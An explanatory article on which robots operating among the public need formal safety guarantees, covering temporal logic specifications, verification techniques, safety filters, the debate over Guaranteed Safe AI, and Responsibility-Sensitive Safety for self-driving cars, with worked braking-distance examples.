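# Which Robots Need Formal Guarantees Before They Operate Among the General Public

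## What a formal guarantee is and which robots it would cover

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a specification if certain assumptions hold. The specification is a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. Engineers have long worked towards such proofs for aircraft controls, for example that the software is never in take-off mode and landing mode at once, and that it eventually brings the aircraft to cruising altitude. Most robots that move among the public, such as self-driving cars, delivery robots, drones, walking robots and robots that help people dress or eat, have no comparable proof.

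In February 2019, researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, to discuss how to change that. The organisers' summary, *Verification and Synthesis of Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), describes two research communities that had largely worked separately: one studied human-robot interaction and built computational models of humans but proved nothing about them, while the other proved things about robots but paid little attention to the human. Fifteen of the participants went on to write *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2021), which circulated as a preprint in 2020 before appearing in *Communications of the ACM*. The article argues that robots need guarantees to get from the laboratory into the world, and it sets out where and how researchers might obtain them.

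### The settings

Kress-Gazit and colleagues sort the field by how robots interact with people rather than by type of machine. Their physical interaction category includes a robotic wheelchair carrying its user and a construction robot sharing a heavy load with a worker. It also includes rehabilitation robots, which can be awkward to specify. Such a robot must keep a patient upright while helping as little as possible, because too much help defeats the therapy. The healthcare category overlaps with this one and includes exoskeletons, prostheses, medicine reminders and exercise coaches. Healthcare robots are difficult to specify because a person's abilities change between morning and evening as well as over months.

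Driving involves people inside the vehicle, in other vehicles, and on foot or bicycles. A specification that only rules out collisions is not enough, because a car could satisfy it by waiting at the slip road until the motorway is empty. The last setting is social collaboration, for instance with a robot at an airport information desk. The robot should not interrupt, and it should say only what is true and relevant. If it doesn't meet these requirements, people will lose trust in it and it will probably fail at its task.

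The article's opening sentence mentions bipeds and drones as signs of how far robots have come, but the article gives them no setting of their own. This gap matters because much of what follows depends on a robot being able to halt. A wheelchair or an information kiosk can usually make itself harmless by halting, but a drone in the air or a biped in mid-stride cannot.

### Writing the rule down

A small wheeled robot might have to meet two requirements. It must always be stationary while a person is within one metre, and it must eventually deliver its parcel.

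The duty to stop is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. The duty to deliver is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. Either one is trivial alone: a robot bolted to the floor never breaks the stopping rule, and a robot that ploughs through a crowd may well deliver. To state both exactly, engineers use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, define its main operators, among them G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until". The parcel robot's specification comes out as

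G (person near ⇒ stopped) ∧ F (delivered)

where ⇒ means "implies" and ∧ means "and". This is linear temporal logic, which deals in the order of events and has no clock. Signal temporal logic adds numbers, so that F with the interval [0, 600] means "within 600 seconds".

The two duties can conflict. If somebody stands next to the robot forever, it must stay still forever, and no controller can deliver the parcel. Engineers usually handle this with assume-guarantee reasoning, in which they prove only that if people and surroundings behave in a stated way, then the robot meets its specification. Here they might assume that people always move away again for long enough to let the robot make some progress. But an if-then statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. So once someone violates the assumption, the theorem still holds, but it puts no limit on what the robot does.

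### Four techniques, from most to least exhaustive

Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe four ways of gaining confidence in a robot and rank them by how much of the robot's possible behaviour each one covers. The more exhaustive a technique is, the more computation it needs and the less detailed its model of the world has to be.

Synthesis is at the top. The engineer writes the specification and an algorithm builds the controller. For the parcel robot, one would divide the pavement into cells, list the possible moves between them, and treat the person as an opponent who may step into any neighbouring cell. The algorithm looks for a strategy that meets the specification whatever the opponent does. Given the two duties alone, it finds none, because the opponent can stand beside the robot. With the assumption added, it may produce a controller that is correct by construction on the grid, though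 a real robot may not stop within one cell. The algorithm has to translate the formula into an automaton, a kind of flowchart that tracks progress towards satisfying it, and Tumova and colleagues note that the automaton's size can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. When the surroundings are unpredictable, some formulas need an automaton of doubly exponential size. A restricted fragment of the logic called GR(1), built around the form "assumptions imply goals", avoids constructing that automaton and needs much less computation.

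Formal verification at design time starts with an existing controller. There are several methods, each with different weaknesses. Model checking explores every state of a discrete model and either confirms that the rule holds or returns a counterexample, such as a run in which the person steps out when the robot is already committed to the next two cells. The number of states tends to become unmanageably large. Reachability analysis handles continuous motion by computing reachable sets, which contain all the positions that the robot or a person could occupy within a given time. If the two sets stay far enough apart while the robot moves, the stopping rule holds. The computed sets are approximations and usually too large. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for one classical version, the computation required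 grows exponentially with the number of variables describing the system.

Theorem proving works with symbols instead of numbers, so that one proof covers every robot whose brakes and reaction times fit the formula. The nearest thing to a proof for the parcel robot is the work of Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*. They used a theorem prover called KeYmaera on models that combine a robot's discrete decisions with its continuous motion. Their simplest result says that a robot avoids all stationary obstacles if it speeds up only when the nearest one is further away than

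v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

where v is the robot's speed, b its braking power, A its maximum acceleration and ε the longest time between two control decisions. The v²/2b is the ordinary braking distance. The rest covers what the robot might do before it next gets to decide, including the extra braking which that would make necessary.

In an example with invented but plausible numbers, the parcel robot is travelling at its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, so A drops out. It brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared and decides every 0.2 seconds, so it needs 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.05 metres to stop. With the one metre from the specification added, it must start braking when a person is 2.05 metres away.

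The algebra is right, but this robot will hit people because the formula is for obstacles that never move. An engineer who uses it in a delivery robot assumes, without stating it, that everybody on the pavement stands still. The robot takes 1.2 seconds to stop. A pedestrian walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second would cover 1.8 metres in that time, and so reaches the robot after about three quarters of a second, while it is still moving at roughly 0.7 metres per second.

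Mitsch and colleagues deal with this by proving several theorems under different assumptions. Their passive safety theorem assumes a known maximum speed V for everything that moves, and guarantees that the robot is never in motion when a collision happens. For the parcel robot, this increases the clearance by V times the stopping time. If V is 1.5 metres per second, the clearance becomes 3.85 metres, which is enough for the walking pedestrian. But a child running at 3 metres per second would reach the robot about a quarter of a second before it stopped. The theorem doesn't cover that child, but it states the assumed maximum speed explicitly, so people can dispute it.

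Passive safety also allows a robot to stop abruptly in front of a cyclist, because it counts a collision against the robot only if the robot is moving. The stronger "passive friendly" version requires the robot to leave the other party enough room to brake, which means making further assumptions about their brakes and reaction time. A cyclist travelling at 5 metres per second, who takes a second to react and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, needs 10 metres. The safety theorems alone don't rule out a robot that never moves. Mitsch and colleagues also proved liveness results, which give conditions under which a robot with these restrictions still reaches its goal.

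Runtime monitoring takes much less work. A runtime monitor is software that checks during operation whether the robot is violating its specification or the world is violating an assumption. It doesn't change the robot's design or prove anything in advance. A monitor for "person within a metre and wheels turning" goes off only once the rule is broken. It is more useful to monitor the assumption that nothing approaches faster than walking pace, because the robot can then brake when something approaching too fast is still eight metres away. A monitor can't detect a violation of the delivery duty unless the duty has a deadline, because without one the parcel could always still arrive later.

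Testing is the least exhaustive of the four techniques and the most realistic. A simulator or a real street can include wet leaves, prams and low sun, none of which appear in the theorems above. According to Mitsch and colleagues, tests can reveal faults but can't show that there are none, while a proof can show that a model has none but can't show that the model is realistic. The robot with the 3.85-metre clearance would have passed a thousand simulated encounters in which every pedestrian walked. Kress-Gazit and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on any one of the techniques alone. The parcel robot seems to support this, since its proof covers every pedestrian who walks, but only a test or a monitor would have revealed the case of the child.

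### Monitor, filter and fallback

The software that steers a modern robot is often too complicated to prove anything about. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the common remedy, which is to leave the main controller unproved and put a verified safety filter between it and the motors. The filter overrides the main controller when the controller's next action could break the specification. It relies on a fallback state that the robot can always reach and remain in without harming anyone. For the parcel robot, this state is standing still.

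In one of the reviewed designs, the filter predicts at every control step what would happen if the robot followed the main controller's command for one more interval and then braked. If the whole predicted run obeys the stopping rule and ends with the robot at rest, the filter allows the command. Otherwise, the robot brakes at once, which is safe because the filter checked that braking maneuver one step earlier. So as long as the robot starts somewhere it can brake safely, it never leaves the region where it can. The proof has to cover the braking, the prediction and the switch to braking, but not the main controller, which could be a neural network or anything else.

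*Human-AI Safety* (2024) contains a theorem that any fallback is sufficient if the monitor accurately predicts whether it will succeed. For the parcel robot, that means predicting where the person will be in 1.2 seconds, so the guarantee still depends on the assumption about speed.

Filters can also be too cautious. Kim and colleagues attribute much of this to filters typically testing whether braking would work, even when the robot's planned path is safe. If the robot is about to steer well clear of someone but could not stop in time by braking, the filter steps in anyway. Gatekeeper, one of the designs they compare, reduces the problem by also checking whether the robot could brake safely later on. *Safety with Agency* (2025) points out that planning for the worst a person might do also makes filters more cautious. A filter of this kind protects only the safety property, so the robot may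 never deliver its parcel.

### Why the public is a different case

In a factory, the engineer can make the assumption true by putting the robot behind a fence, with a gate that cuts the power when it opens. Nobody is then ever within a metre of a moving robot, so how fast people run doesn't matter. Where the fence is removed, the employer can still train the staff, mark the floor and forbid running. Dagstuhl describes robots moving from work physically separated from people to work alongside them in workplaces and homes. A pavement has no gate and nobody to train the people on it, so the engineer can choose a value for V and monitor it but can't enforce it.

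Assumptions about how people will behave are hard to choose because the public is so varied. Kress-Gazit and colleagues remark that robots of a given type are much alike, but that no model of a "typical" human exists. Children run and change direction. A wheelchair user may be unable to step aside, a blind pedestrian may not know that the robot has stopped, and a person with dementia may not understand what it is. An assumed reaction time of one second is wrong for some of these people. People also grow less cautious around machines as they get used to them, so a figure measured in the week a robot arrives could be out of date within months.

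A generous assumption can make a robot impractical. Tumova and colleagues note that overestimating disturbances such as ocean currents may leave no workable plan, while underestimating them may be catastrophic. Raising V to 3 metres per second to include the running child increases the parcel robot's clearance to 5.65 metres, and the robot might hardly move on a busy street. Slowing the robot to 0.5 metres per second brings the clearance back to about 2.8 metres, but the delivery takes three times as long.

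Somebody has to choose the value of V, and that choice determines who the proof protects. Factory workers have at least taken the job, been trained and learned where the robot operates, but a passer-by hasn't agreed to any of the risk and probably doesn't know that this value exists.

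## Four views on what a robot must show before it meets the public

Before the parcel robot goes out on a pavement, its maker must persuade someone, usually a regulator, that it belongs there. People who build robots or study AI safety disagree about what should be required. Some want a proof, some want a record of safe operation, and some want a machine too light and slow to do much damage. Others think a proof about pavements and passers-by would mean very little even if an engineer produced one. Hardly anyone holds any of these views in its pure form, and some names appear under several.

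### Proof first

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for proof on the grounds that testing can miss risks. The argument applies to AI systems in general, and the paper's examples include self-driving cars and household robots. In one hypothetical, a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. Its failure rate is then probably below one per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. That estimate could become wrong because human drivers may grow more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

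A million miles without a failure is fairly weak evidence that a car fails less than once per million miles. If failures happen at random, a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without one. A developer would need about three million miles without a failure to be 95% confident that the car's failure rate is below one per million miles.

Dalrymple and colleagues think that developers of sufficiently risky systems should have to supply a stronger guarantee, built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against both and produces either a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. For a self-driving car, the specification would be a rulebook that ranks some rules above others, and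 the world model would cover other road users, the road layout and the weather. Runtime monitors would check whether the world model still fits. If it doesn't, a backup system with a shorter specification and weaker assumptions would take over, because switching off the controller can't make a moving car safe.

The household robot's specification is much less detailed. Part of it is "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which is written in English rather than as a formula, and the same authors acknowledge that people disagree about what counts as harm.

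They propose describing a set of things a person might do and proving that the specification holds for all of them, because they don't expect anyone to write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and accurate. The parcel robot's V already works this way, since it limits a pedestrian's speed and leaves the rest of her behaviour open.

Roboticists who favour proof acknowledge that it leaves a lot out. Kress-Gazit and colleagues call it "unrealistic" to verify a complete human-robot system, since physical systems are uncertain and people's behaviour varies. Tumova and colleagues likewise accept that the assumption of perfect models of the robot and its environment doesn't hold in practice. Kress-Gazit and colleagues see this as a reason to formalise. An engineer who wants a proof has to write down what she assumes about the person, the robot and the surroundings, so everybody can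 see where the guarantee stops. This is probably the best argument for proof, because testing doesn't force engineers to state their assumptions. For example, tests in which every pedestrian walks assume a maximum speed without anyone having to write it down.

A guarantee can take into account doubt about the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step, a controller proven safe over n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. The parcel robot makes a decision every 0.2 seconds, so a ten-minute delivery has 3,000 steps. With p at one in a million, the guarantee covers at least 99.7% of deliveries. A fleet that makes a thousand deliveries a day could then have about three a day that the guarantee doesn't cover, although most of those would presumably pass without incident. With p at one in ten thousand,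 the figure drops to 74%. The proof doesn't supply p, so somebody has to measure it.

Max Tegmark takes the strictest view. In *Provably Safe AI*, he suggests that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. He isn't discussing delivery robots, and his comparison supports requiring safety bounds but not formal proofs, because drug companies get their bounds from trials on patients rather than from theorems.

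The group's practical work has since moved away from robots. Dalrymple directed Safeguarded AI, a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said the programme would stop focusing narrowly on controlling physical systems and build a broader verification toolkit. His leading candidate for a first demonstration was a firewall. Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the paper, now directs the programme. Her programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), puts cybersecurity first and leaves physical systems until the tools mature. It lists "Robotics in human environments" as one entry in a long appendix of possible applications. Dalrymple made the change because of urgency and the quicker feedback that software gives, not because he had found robots too hard to verify. Still, the programme is unlikely to certify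 a pavement robot soon.

### Demonstrated performance

A pedestrian cares whether the robot will hit her. Injury counts are direct evidence of that, while a theorem about a model is only indirect evidence. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its crash rates with those of human drivers. The United Nations' rules for automated driving call for a safety case from manufacturers, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

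Operating records cover hazards that nobody thought to model, and engineers usually judge machines by them. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson points out that estimates of how often real systems fail come mostly from studies of past results and seldom from predictive models.

Dalrymple and colleagues want a safety case with quantified guarantees, but they allow its arguments to be empirical, theoretical or both. They also list ways to get more out of testing, such as having adversaries try to make the system fail, randomising the conditions in a simulator, or using a fault tree, a diagram that shows how component failures combine. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in a million. But heavy rain can degrade both at once, so the true figure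 might be much closer to one in a thousand.

With numbers like these, a regulator can set a limit on how often harm of a given severity may occur, and check afterwards whether a fleet stays within it. Such a limit is easier to explain to the public than a formula in temporal logic.

But a new robot has no track record. A hundred parcel robots, each travelling at top speed for ten hours a day, would take about ten months to cover a million miles and nearly two and a half years to cover three million. During that time, the data would come from running the robots among people on the pavement. A robot that helps people dress may have only a few dozen users, and its maker might never collect enough hours of use to estimate how often rare injuries happen.

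Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the rate is now below 0.4% per decade. They credit the improvement to a deeper theoretical understanding of civil engineering. Someone who prefers field data could answer that engineers learned much of that theory from the collapses. Both are probably right, but learning from robot failures in the same way would put people near the early models at risk.

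### Limit the machine

Some robots could hardly injure anyone, whatever their software did. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) applies this idea in ISO 12100, its general standard for machinery, by telling designers to remove hazards through the design itself first, then use guards, and rely on warnings last. ISO also publishes limits on how much force and pressure an industrial robot may apply when it touches a worker.

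The reasoning needs only the school formula for kinetic energy, which is half the mass times the square of the speed. If the loaded parcel robot weighs 40 kilograms, it carries 45 joules at 1.5 metres per second and 5 joules at 0.5 metres per second. Cutting the speed to a third cuts the energy to a ninth, and this holds for every pedestrian, including the child who broke the assumption about V. She may still hurt herself by running into the robot, but most of the energy would then come from her own motion.

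Little remains to be proved, and it is relatively easy. Somebody has to show that the robot never exceeds its speed limit, which concerns only the machine. Similarly, one of the programmers who replied to Dickson's essay says that code can carry a proof that it will never run two motors simultaneously in opposite directions. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend starting with modest guarantees. They mention AI hardware that provably stays inside a permitted area or obeys a remote kill switch, which they think may be feasible even if their more ambitious proposals fail. A delivery robot with a motor too weak to exceed walking pace might need no software proof, except on steep hills, where it could roll faster.

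Capping a robot's energy works less well when its job requires energy. A car limited to 5 joules is useless, and an exoskeleton has to be strong enough to hold up an adult. Height is also a problem. A 250-gram drone that falls 20 metres lands with about 49 joules, ignoring air resistance, which is slightly more than the parcel robot has at full speed. A 60-kilogram biped whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres releases around 470 joules. It can fall from a standstill, so limiting its walking speed barely helps.

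The standards bodies' approach has no cap for harm that a robot does without hitting anybody. A robot can block a dropped kerb while a wheelchair user waits in the road, or remind a patient to take the same pills twice.

### Formalisation misses the point

Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool called PropCheck to guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. They proved nothing about the landing or about a short circuit in the computer. Dickson reports that around half of all Mars missions have failed, and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. If those figures are right, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

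He treats self-driving cars as the best test of what proof can do, since lives are at stake and companies have spent heavily on them. Their developers use formal verification, but on simplified models inside the car, and no car comes with a guarantee that it won't crash. He also argues that proof that a drone could never hurt anyone would be worth a great deal of money, so somebody would already be selling such proofs if they were remotely practical.

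That argument has some force, but it doesn't separate what is impossible from what has so far taken too much work. Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the guaranteed-safe paper, replied to Dickson that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones with verification in mind. He also expected AI to make proofs take much less work. Dickson had already granted that AI would help with the proofs, but he thinks the hard part comes earlier, in modelling the world and writing the specification. This seems right for robots among the public, since choosing V for the parcel robot was harder than doing the algebra.

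Another of Dickson's objections, that it is hard to know whether the machine on the street matches the one in the proof, applies especially well to robots. The theorem about the parcel robot assumes that its brakes slow it by 1.5 metres per second squared. If worn pads manage only 1.0, the robot needs nearly 40 centimetres more to stop, and the proof no longer applies to it. Dickson concludes that guarantees for physical systems would need intensive, continuous inspection. Nora Ammann's reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggests cryptographic checks that tie a certificate to a particular system, but these wouldn't measure brake wear. Still, many countries already inspect cars regularly, so the need for inspection seems to be a practical burden rather than a reason to reject guarantees.

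The deepest disagreement is about how precise a model has to be. Dickson argues that a strong guarantee about a system that interacts with people would need precise models of human bodies and minds. He notes that researchers at Google spent years mapping a millionth of one brain and ended up with 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann answers that a model can be true without being precise. For example, a model can correctly put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the exact temperature. She calls such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen and perhaps more. Ammann and Agustín Martínez Suñé both reject the idea that a guarantee must promise zero failures, and Martínez Suñé objects that Dickson misdescribes the proposal on this point. A guarantee can also be a proof that the chance of failure is at most 1%.

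Ammann's own example from robotics is a more difficult case for her position. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation and approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot was good enough to beat most human players, but nobody has a certified bound on the approximation's error. She proposes that a monitor could detect when reality differs from the model and switch to a backup controller. That would be sensible, but the guarantee would then depend on the monitor and the backup rather than on the model of the bat.

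She then concedes that her approach is less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless those actions average out over large numbers, as demand does across an electricity grid's millions of customers. This limitation matters more here than anything Dickson wrote, because a delivery robot's safety can depend on how one child acts.

Avoiding collisions may not require a model of what the child wants, since a bound on how fast she can run could be used instead. But a robot that has to reassure a person with dementia would need a sound overapproximation of human psychology. A commenter on Ammann's reply asks how anyone would produce one, and nobody seems to have a good answer. The objection is therefore much stronger for social robots than for delivery robots.

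Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, goes further and argues that there are limits in principle to specifying correct behaviour. Part of the argument is a proof that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, a class of problems with no known efficient general method. This proof supports the argument less than it might appear to, because NP-completeness concerns the worst case and engineers routinely solve large problems of this class in practice.

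Some of the most useful doubts about formal guarantees in human-robot interaction come from people who want them. Kress-Gazit and colleagues admit that their field has rarely formalised what "correct" behaviour is. They call even finding the right parameters for how people vary "a seemingly impossible task". A robot must also seem safe to the person beside it, which may require a wider margin than safety itself does. And the field has no agreed way to rank failures, which range from standing slightly too close to someone to dropping an object the robot and the person were carrying together. Kress-Gazit and colleagues present these problems as a research programme, but a sceptic could see them as a reason to fund user studies instead.

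### Where the views meet and where they part

Much of what these views ask for can be combined. The parcel robot's maker could cap its speed at 0.5 metres per second, prove that it brakes in time for anyone moving slower than V, and monitor for people who move faster. The maker could then work out from the fleet's records how often that happens, which is the p that the proof couldn't supply. Dickson himself expects formal verification to help make cars and drones safer. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* is the other main critique that Ammann answers, is "broadly a fan" of verified software as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for other safety work.

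Even the harshest critics of formal guarantees support runtime monitoring. One of them calls it "risible" to claim that anyone will verify non-trivial safety properties, but thinks monitoring is an excellent idea. A robot with a guarantee would still need a monitor, because the guarantee holds only under certain conditions, such as nobody nearby running, and something has to detect when those conditions fail. The same critic overlooks this in arguing that monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee.

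No single rule about when a robot may operate among the public is compatible with all four views. If a robot has a good safety case but no proof, someone who insists on proof would keep it away from the public, while someone who trusts performance would allow it. This disagreement consists of six narrower ones, most of which are strongest for a particular kind of robot.

- What may a proof assume about people? A maximum running speed comes from human bodies, but a self-driving car also has to assume that other drivers will mostly behave themselves, since a determined one can always cause a crash.
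- Does the robot have a fallback state? Without one, a safety filter has nothing to switch to, which is the difficulty with a drone above a crowd.
- How much contact is permissible? "Never touch a person" is easy to specify and useless for a robot that helps someone into a coat. Capping the machine and proving things about it both require a number for acceptable force.
- Which social norms can anyone express as rules? Engineers can give a minimum distance in metres, but it's less obvious how they would write down "don't be patronising".
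- How far does a proof reach through learned components? The stopping rule begins with "person near", and in most modern robots a neural network decides whether that is true.
- What are accident records worth? They may be the only evidence that covers everything, or they may describe last year's software among last year's pedestrians.

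## What self-driving vehicles may assume about other road users

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has other vehicles in front, behind and on both sides. If the drivers beside it steer into its lane at the same moment, it can't get away. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, use this situation to show that "never collide" is the wrong specification for a self-driving car, because no action by the car can protect it against every possible move by its neighbours. Any road with more than two lanes will put the car in this position, so an engineer who insisted on the specification could not let it drive.

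A rule that a self-driving car must never make anyone else slow down could keep it from joining a busy motorway. If traffic moves at 30 metres per second and the car must keep two seconds of clearance in front and behind without anybody adjusting, it needs a gap of at least 120 metres. When a car passes every two seconds, the average spacing is only 60 metres, so the joining car could wait on the slip road for a very long time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject such a rule for lane changes because it would block traffic. Human drivers merge into smaller gaps because they expect, usually correctly, that the driver behind will slow down a little.

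A useful proof has to assume something about other drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, took their assumptions from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care to avoid harming others. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), starts from five rules: a driver should not hit the car in front, should not cut in recklessly, should not take the right of way unless it has been given, should be careful where visibility is limited, and should avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another.

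The guarantee is that a car following these rules should never be to blame for a crash, though it may still be in one. This seems fair between two drivers who both know the rules, but it is harder to accept when a child breaks the assumption about how other road users will behave.

### How far behind is far enough

In the simplest case, two cars travel along a one-lane road, the rear car at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. The front car suddenly brakes, and the rear car must not hit it.

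The engineer assumes that the front car never brakes harder than some limit b_max. At that rate, it travels v_f²/(2·b_max) before it stops.

The rear car starts to brake after a response time t. Because it may have been speeding up when the front car braked, the engineer assumes that it accelerates at its maximum rate a for the whole of t. In that time it covers v_r·t + a·t²/2 and reaches a speed of v_r + a·t. It then brakes at b_min or harder, so it stops within a further (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min).

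The gap it needs at the start is its own total minus the front car's stopping distance:

d = v_r·t + a·t²/2 + (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If this comes out negative, because the front car is much faster, the required gap is zero.

This calculation compares only the places where the two cars stop, so a proof must also rule out an earlier collision. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, does this by considering how the two speeds can change. The gap shrinks only while the rear car is faster. Because b_min is smaller than b_max, once the rear car is faster it stays faster until it stops. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops. If the rear car were guaranteed to brake harder than the front car ever would, the gap might be smallest somewhere in between, and the formula would no longer be enough.

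In one example, two cars travel at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a maximum acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, a b_min of 4 and a b_max of 8. The rear car covers 7.9 metres before it brakes and 34.0 metres while braking. The front car stops in 14.1 metres, so the safe distance is 27.8 metres. If the engineer sets b_min at 6 instead, the rear car brakes in 22.7 metres and the safe distance falls to 16.5. The proof is the same in both cases, so the difference of eleven metres comes entirely from the assumed value of b_min. Another set of values that Hasuo quotes, with a response time of 0.3 seconds and an acceleration of 2, gives a safe distance of 21 metres.

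The car's maker can test b_min because it describes the car's own braking, although a wet road could still make the value wrong. The value of b_max is an assumption about a stranger's car. If that car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops in 2.8 metres less than the engineer allowed for, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 4.7 metres per second. A higher b_max would protect against this but lengthen the required gap. If the engineer assumed that the car in front could stop instantly, the gap in the example would be 41.9 metres.

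Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic couldn't flow normally under that last assumption. They want regulators to set the values, because the values determine what human and robotic drivers may expect of others.

A safe distance also needs a rule for what to do when the gap becomes too small, for instance because the front car has slowed down. In RSS, this rule is called the proper response. The rear car must start braking at b_min or harder within t seconds, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not set off until the gap is safe. Each such episode ends without a collision and the next one starts from a safe gap, so by induction the rear car never hits the front one.

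### What the proofs cover

Ichiro Hasuo, a computer scientist at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, describes each RSS rule as a condition paired with a proper response. The condition is something the car can check now, such as whether the gap is larger than d. If the car starts the proper response while the condition holds, it avoids a collision. The car can therefore use current distances and speeds to check that it will be able to avoid a collision.

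The proof that each rule prevents collisions assumes that other vehicles behave responsibly. Other road users are entitled to assume the same about the self-driving car, so Hasuo also asks for a proof that the proper response is itself responsible. He admits that his own argument for this is informal, because nobody has defined the five principles exactly. Whether the car has behaved as a careful driver should is therefore still a matter of judgement.

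Hasuo sees two obstacles to proving a whole car safe in this way. The software is too complicated, and every driving situation needs its own rule and proof. He handles the complexity with a safety filter like the ones described earlier, which starts the proper response when the car is about to violate every RSS condition. In situations that no rule covers yet, the car relies on its main controller, and the guarantee does not apply.

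*Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to verify the RSS following distance. In its model the rear car may choose any acceleration that RSS permits, so the proof covers every controller that follows the RSS rules. The paper also proves the case of two cars approaching each other on a single lane, where both have to brake.

They then proved that if the rear car follows even slightly closer than d, some behaviour that the rules permit ends in a crash. Making RSS less cautious on a single lane therefore requires changing an assumption or adding another response, such as swerving.

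A proof about a model doesn't rule out mistakes in the code. Strauss and Mitsch therefore proved that their translation from the model into Python keeps the safety property, although they ignored rounding errors in computer arithmetic. They also derived a runtime monitor from the model and tested it in simulation on a deliberately faulty controller, which kept accelerating for one step after it should have begun to brake. The monitor raised the alarm at that step, and braking then would have prevented the crash that followed.

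These machine-checked proofs don't cover sideways movement. Strauss and Mitsch can treat each direction of travel separately because a car has to stop before it can reverse. But a car can drift left and then right without stopping, so their method doesn't easily extend to sideways movement. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cover sideways movement with pen-and-paper proofs. It would be good to have a computer check that part too, because a car depends most on other drivers' cooperation when it merges or changes lanes.

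Junctions are harder still, because a car that brakes while turning may stop directly in front of an oncoming one. In *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023) studied one car turning across the path of another when both have a green light. They asked from which positions and speeds the turning car could be sure of avoiding a collision by braking as hard as possible. Their program worked backwards from the possible outcomes and, with a little human help, found a condition for this in a couple of minutes.

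A simulator test of the condition covered 2,916 combinations of starting positions and speeds, each with eight versions of the oncoming driver, for a total of 23,328 runs. None of the 2,296 combinations that met the condition led to a crash. Of the 620 that didn't meet it, 558 (90%) led to a crash with at least one of the eight drivers. The other 62 never did, so the condition is slightly too cautious.

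The absence of crashes in the simulations is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the simulated oncoming driver always brakes when she sees a car in her way, as the proof assumes. None of the eight drivers is distracted by a phone. The simulations show that the researchers probably made no mistakes in their algebra or code, but they can't show how often real drivers brake in time.

A correct theorem can also be applied to a situation it doesn't cover. Haydon and colleagues cite a report that a simulated car behaved dangerously at a junction even though a published RSS software library was protecting it. The library was essentially applying the following-distance rule, which doesn't address crossing traffic.

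### Crashes between other people

RSS checks a self-driving car against one other vehicle at a time. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, object that this allows the car to help cause a crash it isn't part of. For example, it might brake repeatedly until the driver behind it does the same and a third driver runs into her.

One analysis rewrites part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in deontic logic, a formal language for obligations and permissions. In the version it uses, an agent who could refrain from bringing something about but doesn't refrain counts as bringing it about. RSS doesn't oblige a car to refrain from facilitating a crash between two other cars, so under this logic it permits the car to facilitate one.

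Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already explained why they look at one pair of cars at a time. If the rules also required a driver to speed up when someone approached too fast from behind, she might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front at the same time. Checking each neighbour separately, with rules designed for it, avoids such contradictions and keeps the computation small. They also proved that no collisions occur if all road users follow the rules. By that reasoning, the third driver in the example was following too closely and is at fault for the crash.

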